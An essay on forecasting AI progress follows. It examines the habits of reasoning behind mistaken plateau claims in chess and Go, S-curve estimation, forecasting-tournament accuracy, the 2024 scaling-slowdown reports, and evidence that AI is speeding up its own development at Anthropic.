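Dreyfus was a philosopher when he wrote that digital computers were near their limits. Berliner was writing a chess program when he concluded that the usual design could not reach master level, and Hyatt had co-written a world champion program before he pushed back his chess forecast by at least ten years. All three made the same kind of error despite their different backgrounds, so occupation can't explain it. Most plateau claims come from seven habits of reasoning, several of which start from correct observations.

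### Taking one method's limit for the field's

The gains from a new way of building a game program usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and then leveling off. Someone who sees one method level off is right about that method, but progress across the whole field slows only if no other method is ready to take over.

Suppose the best programs at some game start at a rating of 1200. One method can add 700 points in all, and a second method, which nobody has heard of yet, can add another 700. The gain from each method by year t is

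700 / (1 + e^(−0.4(t − m)))

where m is the year in which the method has delivered half its gain. Let m be 10 for the first method and 24 for the second. The spacing follows a rule from Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, who estimates that he has fitted 15,000 to 20,000 such curves. He found that one process succeeds another most smoothly if the new one is 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete.

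In year 14, a forecaster works out the first method's curve exactly. It levels off at 1900, and the best programs are already at 1795, so he announces that progress is nearly over.

| Year | His forecast | Actual rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1782 | 1795 | 13 |
| 16 | 1842 | 1869 | 27 |
| 18 | 1873 | 1931 | 58 |
| 20 | 1887 | 2005 | 118 |
| 22 | 1894 | 2111 | 217 |
| 24 | 1897 | 2247 | 350 |

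For several years the forecaster seems to be right, as the yearly gain falls from 70 points in year 10 to 31 in year 17. If each rating has a standard error of 25 points, about what 200 games without draws would give, he needs a gap of about 50 points between the ratings and his curve to be fairly sure that the curve has failed. The gap first reaches that size in year 18. By year 24 the programs are improving as fast as they ever did.

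He could not have foreseen his error from the ratings up to year 14. If the second method had come ten years later, he would have looked right until year 28, yet the rating in year 14 would have been only 12 points lower. Go programs went through something like this twice. Those built on hand-written rules had nearly stopped improving before tree search arrived in 2006, and progress with tree search slowed before neural networks arrived.

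### Estimating a ceiling from early data

The forecaster in the example knew the first curve exactly, but real forecasters have to estimate it, which is very hard before the turning point, where growth is fastest. *Distinguishing logistic curves* compares the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which has a ceiling of 1, with the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x), which has no ceiling. Up to the turning point at x = 0, the two differ by at most 0.02.

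In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) generated artificial data from a logistic curve and tried to estimate the curve's ceiling. With data only up to the turning point, his software found no answer. With data up to x = 2, it found one, but the highest estimate was twice the lowest. With data up to x = 3, the highest was still 31% above the lowest.

Some of this difficulty is mathematical, so better software can't remove it. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) studied products that spread mainly by imitation. They proved that no unbiased method can estimate the eventual number of buyers, N, from fewer than about N^(2/3) purchases. For a million eventual buyers, that is 10,000 purchases. This is only 1% of the total, but because sales grow exponentially at first, reaching it takes about two-thirds of the time until sales peak. The growth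 rate is much easier to estimate, so a forecaster can know how fast something is growing and have almost no idea where it will stop. The theorem doesn't apply directly to chess or Go, because playing strength doesn't spread from buyer to buyer, but forecasters there face a similar problem.

Estimates of the ceiling improve as more of the curve becomes visible. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, a study by Modis and Alain Debecker, used about 35,000 fits to simulated data. With at least half the curve visible and errors under 10% in each data point, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true value nine times out of ten. This margin assumes that there is only one curve. In the example, the forecaster estimated the first method's ceiling perfectly, and programs still passed it by hundreds of points.

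Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis warns that fitting programs place the ceiling as early and as low as possible. He tried to compensate for this, but his own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) gives an extreme example, a fitted ceiling of about 3 gigawatts for one country's solar capacity, which was almost exactly what the country had already installed.

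A forecaster can partly allow for new methods by fitting a trend to the whole field's record. When marketing managers told Modis that a competitor might launch a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened in the years his data covered. If it had happened many times, the trend already included the effect of such launches. Levy's line through the chess ratings likewise included the effect of earlier new methods.

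A recent plateau claim depended heavily on the choice of curve. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. It reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models and dated its turning point to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They measured errors in the horizon itself rather than its logarithm, so the latest few models, which had by far the longest horizons, largely determined the fit. When they used separate curves for basic ability and reasoning, the turning point for reasoning moved to June 2026.

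Ge and colleagues presented a plateau as plausible but did not firmly forecast one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released deviated from their curve. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), growth was still exponential at the last point in METR's series, in May 2026.

### Assuming that effort will stay the same

Plateau claims usually assume that work on a problem will continue at the same scale. That looked reasonable for Go in 2013. Individuals or pairs had written nine of the 14 programs that Grace listed in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, and university groups had written the rest. DeepMind then gave AlphaGo a much larger team and hardware that no hobbyist could afford.

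Projects tend to attract more money when their goal starts to look near. According to the Computer History Museum, wins over grandmasters by Hitech and Deep Thought made the world championship seem within reach, and IBM joined the effort. The earlier trend reflected only what smaller teams could do. Belief in a limit can instead reduce investment. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites a study of disk drives in which firms' predictions of a limit were self-fulfilling because the firms moved their resources to competing technologies.

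Money alone did not end the Go plateau of the 1990s. The Ing Foundation's top prize expired unclaimed. DeepMind's money had a much larger effect because, by 2014, Go programmers had methods that could use more people and faster machines.

### Treating the best human as a limit

People can easily assume that play can't get much better than the champion's, because they have never seen a stronger player. This may be why Go professionals estimated that they were only two to four handicap stones short of perfect play, and why one of them doubted that AlphaGo could reach 9-dan level mostly by playing itself.

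Chess programs showed no sign of a barrier at the level of the best human. Grace found that the top rating on the Swedish list rose fairly smoothly by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. The rise was almost as fast after programs passed the human champion as before, though faster test computers contributed to the gains.

The idea is more convincing for a program that only imitates people, because human games contain few examples of better-than-human play. AlphaGo overcame this limit by playing against itself.

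### Reading a weakness as a bound

Hyatt saw that his program misjudged isolated pawns and concluded that the world champion was safe for many years. Engineers who make computer chips reasoned in much the same way about optical lithography, which prints circuits by projecting light through a pattern onto silicon. The smallest feature it can print is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the aperture is a measure of the lens and k depends on the optics and chemicals. Henderson reconstructs how experts used this formula in the late 1970s. They took k to be 1 and the largest usable aperture to be 0.167, and doubted that they could go below a wavelength of 0.24 micrometres. This gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres, so they expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

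The formula was correct, but the values put into it changed. Lens makers reached apertures of about 0.43, and manufacturers lowered k to 0.8. With these values, light of the same wavelength can print features of about 0.45 micrometres. By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and were again predicting that optical lithography would lose its lead within three or four years. Henderson concluded that the experts had mistaken current performance for an absolute limit.

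The horizon effect in chess never disappeared either, but programmers kept reducing the harm it did.

### Correcting for the last mistake

Levy said that years of overly optimistic predictions had taught him to expect less. Thompson passed on the same lesson in 2012 to an audience that mostly expected Go milestones to come later than they did. In the pooled forecasts, practitioners and outsiders both tended to predict chess milestones slightly too early and Go milestones much too late. We would expect this pattern if people who had seen optimists fail at chess became too cautious about Go.

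But correcting for past failures doesn't explain all the pessimism. The first shogi programmers were also too pessimistic, although they had no earlier failures of their own to correct for. By 1997 the most recent mistaken forecasts in chess, such as Hyatt's, had also been too pessimistic, so anyone correcting for them should have become more optimistic about Go, as Hsu did in 2007. The lesson forecasters took from chess therefore depended on whether they remembered Simon's excessive optimism or Dreyfus's excessive pessimism.

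### Moving the goal

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought that an unbeatable program would have general intelligence and moods, and might say that it was "bored with chess" and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue refuted this supposed ceiling on specialized programs 18 years later. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recalled in a later review that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he admitted that hindsight might be affecting his memory.

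Hofstadter gave up his position in two stages. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won its first game against Kasparov, he said he used to think that chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He still believed music and literature were beyond such programs. In May 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was there. He had first begun to have doubts about how far away advanced AI was as chess programs improved during the 1980s and 1990s.

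Others also revised their view of what chess could prove. Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, published after the 1997 match, argued that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot, and compared it to a calculator, which does arithmetic without a mind. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord considered the ability to create, for example by writing fiction, the true test of intelligence.

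These arguments are reasonable. A specialized machine had won at chess, so the game evidently didn't require general intelligence. But once a program succeeds at a task, people stop citing it as a test of intelligence and discuss only the tasks that programs still can't do. Anyone who judges the field by those tasks alone will always think it is stuck.

### How many slowdowns were real?

Some plateau claims were accurate descriptions of the time. The table lists five possible slowdowns in chess and Go.

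| Game and period | Evidence | Length | Real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, about 1968 to 1973 | No program held a stable rating above Class C | At least 5 years | Yes |
| Go, 1990s | No new handicap record in the Ing contest | 3 years | Doubtful |
| Go, about 2000 to 2006 | Faster processors barely helped | About 6 years | Yes |
| Chess, 2008 to 2013 | Top ratings did not rise | About 5 years | Doubtful |
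| Go, about 2012 to 2015 | Gain of about one grade on the KGS server | About 3 years | Yes |

The gap in the Ing contest is doubtful evidence of a plateau because each new record required an improvement of two stones. A program that gained a stone a year would have set a record only every second year, so three years without one may mean only one year without progress. Grace's data for chess after 2008 come from rating lists that can't show whether playing strength had stopped improving. On one list, all the top programs lost about 200 points at the start of 2012, probably because the testers had changed their methods. On the Swedish list, the top rating fell about as often as it rose, even though the older programs were still available.

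That leaves three real slowdowns, lasting about 14 years in total. Nine of those years were in Go, out of the thirty before 2017. None of the three is known to have lasted ten years, but slowdowns in other technologies have been longer. According to Sood and Tellis, gas-discharge lighting barely improved for almost 20 years, fell behind a rival and then regained the lead. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) found that, across 25 technologies in six markets, a model of sudden improvements separated by waits predicted performance better than smooth S-curves did.

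If we take the three real slowdowns to have lasted five, six and three years, the claim "progress will stay slow for two more years" would have been true in eight of those 14 years, or 57%, because it had to be made at least two years before a slowdown ended. But people need time to notice a slowdown. If that took two years, they could have made the claim only after the first two years of each slowdown. That leaves eight years, and the claim would have been true in three of them, or 38%. Saying "this will never work" about the whole field would have been wrong every time.

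Astral Codex Ten suggests expecting a trend that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. Under one version of this rule, something that has lasted n years has an n/(n + 2) chance of lasting two more, which is 60% for a three-year-old slowdown. Two of the three real slowdowns did last two more years, but three cases are too few to test the rule well.

The modest claim had some practical value. In early 2013, a forecaster who extended Go programs' trend of one grade a year would have expected them to gain two more grades by early 2015. They gained less than one, so a forecast of slow progress would have been more than a grade closer. The same forecast made in early 2015 would have been badly wrong, because by October AlphaGo was more than five grades above Crazy Stone.

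### Telling a pause from a ceiling

Some plateaus do last. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Astral Codex Ten argues that a good engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type of engine, and that an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for a better one. Checkers programs reached a different kind of limit when Schaeffer's team found a way to play that they proved never loses.

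| Sign | What it suggests | Visible at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computers barely help | The current method is nearly exhausted | Yes, in Go before 2006 |
| A new method is improving quickly from a low level | The slowdown will soon end | Yes, in Go from late 2014 |
| Only small teams have tried | A larger effort could speed up progress | Yes, in Go throughout |
| A calculation independent of the trend gives the limit | The plateau will last | Yes, for airspeed |
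| Nobody has a reason to pay for the next step | The plateau will last | Yes, for airspeed |

These signs are easier to see now that the outcomes are known, and each rests on only one or two cases. In chess, the most useful evidence was missing when Berliner made his claim. Thompson's matches between copies of Belle showed that deeper search still improved play, but he did not publish them until 1982. Someone could have run a similar experiment in 1973, though with slower machines and shallower searches.

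The clearest sign of coming progress was a new method, which in Go appeared only about a year before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. A forecaster in 2003 had no such sign, but could see that faster computers were not helping and that the teams were small. This was enough to conclude that Go needed a different method, but not to predict when someone would find one.

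## What does the record imply for forecasting AI in general?

People who forecast AI in other fields are as unsure as chess and Go forecasters were about when the next new method will arrive, and they usually have worse data. Few other tasks have all the advantages of chess and Go, where programs can play millions of games against themselves, the rules determine who won, and the results give ratings whose trend anyone can extend by a few years.

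### Which tasks resemble board games?

| Task | Fixed rules | Cheap and reliable scoring | Unlimited practice without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes, through self-play |
| Mathematical proof | Yes, in a formal language | Yes, for problems stated formally | Mostly, if the program can find suitable problems |
| Programming | Mostly | Only as good as the tests | Mostly, for tasks with tests |
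| Laboratory science | No | Slow and expensive | Only in simulation |
| Open-ended work | No | No | No |

Mathematical proof comes closest to a board game. Software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a program can attempt millions of proofs and learn from the ones that pass. But proof has no equivalent of the opponent in self-play, which is always about equally strong and so keeps the games instructive. A program that fails to prove a hard theorem may learn nothing from the attempt. The checking software also can't measure whether a theorem is worth proving.

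A computer can often run a program's tests in seconds, but code that passes them may be hard to maintain or may do something the user didn't want. In laboratory science, an experiment can take months, and simulations help only where scientists already know the rules well. Open-ended work, such as managing a company, has no agreed score, and competent judges may still disagree about a decision years later.

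When a task is easy to score, programs can learn from the scores and forecasters can extend the trend in them. The best data therefore come from tasks on which we would expect the fastest progress, so the rate of progress measured on them is probably too high for other work.

Most benchmarks, the tests used to measure AI models, also have a maximum score. A benchmark can't show which of two models is better if both answer every question correctly, whereas two Go programs can always play each other. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

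### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025.

The institute's summary highlights four of the questions about AI. Three are about performance on benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What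 did forecasters get right and wrong*, that the two groups gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, when a coin toss would have scored 0.25.

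The four results can be judged together if each figure is treated as the chance a group gave to progress at least as fast as what actually happened. For a calibrated forecaster, each figure is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, so four of them should average about 50%. If the four were independent, an average of 9.7% or less would occur about once in 1,000 trials, and an average of 24.6% or less about once in 25. But all four outcomes depended on the same few years of progress in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

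The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on all four of these AI questions, but less accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which explains both results. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

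This partly repeats the pattern from chess and Go, where practitioners did somewhat better than outsiders, though most of their advantage in chess depended on when IBM happened to finish Deep Blue. In both cases, optimism made insiders' forecasts more accurate when progress was fast, but neither case shows that insiders can predict when progress will be fast.

Two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

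An earlier set of forecasts had missed in the same direction. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for the following four years. They expected the best score on MATH to rise from about 7% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. But a third benchmark, on recognizing images altered to fool the model, improved more slowly than they expected.

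### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record on this measure, METR's 80% time horizon, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. This result was already above the public's median forecast and within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

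The experts' answer implies a doubling every 216 days, which is close to the long-run rate of 210 days given by ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. But he noted that the doubling time had shortened to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. His figures are for 50% success, but if the 2025 rate also applied at 80%, the record would reach 5.6 hours by the end of 2026.

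The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for a time horizon of eight hours. If their forecast for the end of 2026 were right, the horizon would then need only 1.2 more doublings to reach eight hours, and taking until 2030 would mean one doubling every 2.4 to 3.2 years. They seem to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow to a quarter of its speed or less. Hyatt's 1993 chess forecast had the same flaw, since his estimate of the gap to Kasparov implied a much earlier date than the one he gave. The experts may have had a reason that Hyatt lacked, because METR could run out of long tasks to test models on. The superforecasters' median of 2028 requires a much smaller slowdown.

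Other recent forecasts overestimated the speed of AI progress. Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon, at 50% success, by about August 2025. That month, he judged that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

Forecasts also overestimated AI's effects on employment. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of the people surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce the number of employees at their organizations. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, while 39% expected reductions in the following year. Evidently, people can know their own organization and still misjudge its future staffing. This overestimate doesn't show that AI was less capable than they had thought, because an employer can have a capable program and still keep its staff.

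### The slowdown reports of late 2024

Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. For several years they had improved their models mainly by using more text, larger networks and more computation in this stage, called pre-training. In November 2024 news organizations reported that this was no longer working as well. The Information wrote that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had seen a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to its next large model, code-named Orion, than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some employees doubted that Orion was reliably better at programming. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

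The reports relied mostly on anonymous employees and on models that outsiders could not test. But they gave two plausible explanations. Companies were running short of new, high-quality text, and each larger training run cost much more than the last.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered on social media that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in an interview that month that scaling would probably continue, though a shortage of data was one of the things that could stop it. Neither published measurements to settle the matter, and both ran companies that needed investors to believe in further progress. Sutskever had an interest too, since his new company had less money and would benefit if scale mattered less.

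The claim about pre-training held up fairly well at first. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and Altman warned that it would not set records on benchmarks. In August, Greenblatt observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. Later progress in pre-training is harder to judge, because companies seldom publish how good a model was before the later stages of training.

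The claim that AI itself was slowing down was wrong. In September 2024, two months before the reports, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running page of short posts begun that year, later noted that the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. METR's time horizon also grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, and the Mythos result of May 2026 was twice the record of a few weeks earlier.

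People who applied the reports to the whole field therefore mistook the limit of one method for a limit of the field, as forecasters had during earlier plateaus. This time they could have avoided the mistake, because the new method was already on sale.

Longer-term forecasts followed the recent news. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, in 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures project pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland changed theirs to earlier dates.

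### Experts, employees and the public disagree

In spring 2026, the institute's panel also made forecasts about AGI. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

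*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic employees expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the employees think AI could by then handle at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of American workers expect this of their own jobs. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults and that the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do.

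These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. A program could make a great discovery in one science long before it outperformed 90% of professionals in every office occupation, just as Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else. The survey of staff and the public is a better test, because both groups answered mostly the same questions and 2030 is near. Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model. According to the Korean summary, the median result for American economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. The respondents did not state these figures themselves, but official statistics will show which was closer.

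Part of the difference may come from experience. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff know what the newest models can do, but many presumably write software or run experiments on computers, where AI can check much of its own work. Their experience may be a poor guide to nursing or law. They also benefit if customers and investors believe AI will advance quickly, while many members of the public could lose their jobs if it does.

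The panel's stakes are less obvious. Some of its experts work in the AI industry and depend on it for their careers, while its superforecasters mainly have a reputation to protect. More importantly, the panel itself decides whether AGI has arrived, so a sceptical majority could delay the official date, much as shogi professionals delayed the matches that would have shown how strong the programs were.

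### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

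In Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the main public evidence, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. An Elo gap of 100 points means the same expected score anywhere on the scale, but it is less certain that ten points at the top of such an index represent as much progress as ten points lower down.

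METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the rate has doubled, this means it would have risen by a fifth without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, each company sped up once, and AI assistance need not have caused either change. One of METR's results fits this fairly well. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4, as we would expect if some developers had sped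 up before the comparison began. METR suggested two other reasons, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

The next year or two may show which explanation is better. If AI's help is the main cause, the rate of progress should keep rising as the models improve. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent this in the coming year. If a late start with reinforcement learning is the cause, progress should continue at about the new rate.

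Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models. It acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

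Anthropic may want investors to hear about rapid progress, but it may also want to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

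In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work. Even if they were right, an experiment that takes an hour to write may wait days for a computer and may not improve the model at all. Press summaries also left out the qualification that the tasks were well specified. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with a summary saying only that the company develops its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Berliner's three-year forecast for chess became a four-year forecast within two months in much the same way.

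### How to make a better forecast

A forecaster should first decide what observation would settle the question. The institute's AGI question specifies a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote to its summary describes the milestone as beating top human performance in most non-physical work, which could take years longer. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures project, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The definition is clear enough to reason about, but no company is likely to face that choice in public. When a milestone has several reasonable definitions, giving a date for each is safer. In chess, the first match victory and clear superiority were more than nine years apart.

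Forecasters should also state how much effort they assume. The ten-year forecasts made for Go in 2014 were reasonable if one or two programmers kept working on each program, but not if a company with DeepMind's resources joined in. Someone forecasting AI today could give one date if spending keeps growing and another if it stops growing. Readers could then tell whether an error came from misjudging the technology or the spending.

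Extrapolating more than one measure helps show how uncertain a forecast is. In 2015, games between programs suggested that programs would not beat Go champions until about 2022, while handicap games against people suggested 2016 or earlier. For the eight-hour software task, extrapolating from the April 2026 record gives March 2027 with the 135-day doubling time and September 2027 with the 210-day one. The gap between such forecasts is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because all the measures could be misleading in the same way.

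The errors in the chess and Go forecasts suggest how wide a forecaster's range should be. Half of the practitioners' forecasts in the pooled record were within a factor of about two of the actual wait, and half of the outsiders' were within a factor of three and a half. A practitioner whose best guess is 10 years should put only about a 50% chance on the range from 5 to 20 years. An outsider with the same best guess would need a range from 3 to 35 years. The institute's median expert, whose best guess for AGI was 24 years away, gave a 50% range of 13 to 39 years. That is narrower than even the practitioners' record would justify, though the forecast was conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which rules out the latest dates.

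The same calculation should include the chance of "never". The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the other 20% lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40% and moves the date for an even chance to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately. The average from the 1989 chess survey at Edmonton also left out "never", since it excluded everyone who said that a computer would never beat the champion. A person who says "never" but means a 5% chance should say 5%, which can be scored and later revised.

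### A small and selected sample

Two board games and a few surveys are very little evidence about AI in general. They are also a biased sample, since we remember the forecasts about chess and Go partly because the machines won. Even if most predicted breakthroughs never happen, sceptics will look wrong in a history of two that did. We can't use these two cases to estimate how often "never" is the right answer, and anyone who concludes from Deep Blue and AlphaGo that AI will soon master everything else is ignoring the failures that got less attention.

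The objection is right about dates and rates of progress. We can't use a chess program's rating to predict when AI will run a laboratory, and the table of tasks gives reasons to expect slower progress where scoring is slow or disputed. The objection is also a good reason not to assume that every plateau will end.

The advice about method depends less on chess and Go. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its questions before anyone knew the answers, and some covered technologies that progressed more slowly than optimists expected, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Extending the trend still did as well as the experts' forecasts. Defining a milestone and stating a range make a mistaken forecast easier to recognize, so both would be sensible even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

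More evidence is due in 2030, when the tournament's next group of questions resolves. One is whether Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 expected Go to take about another decade, will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
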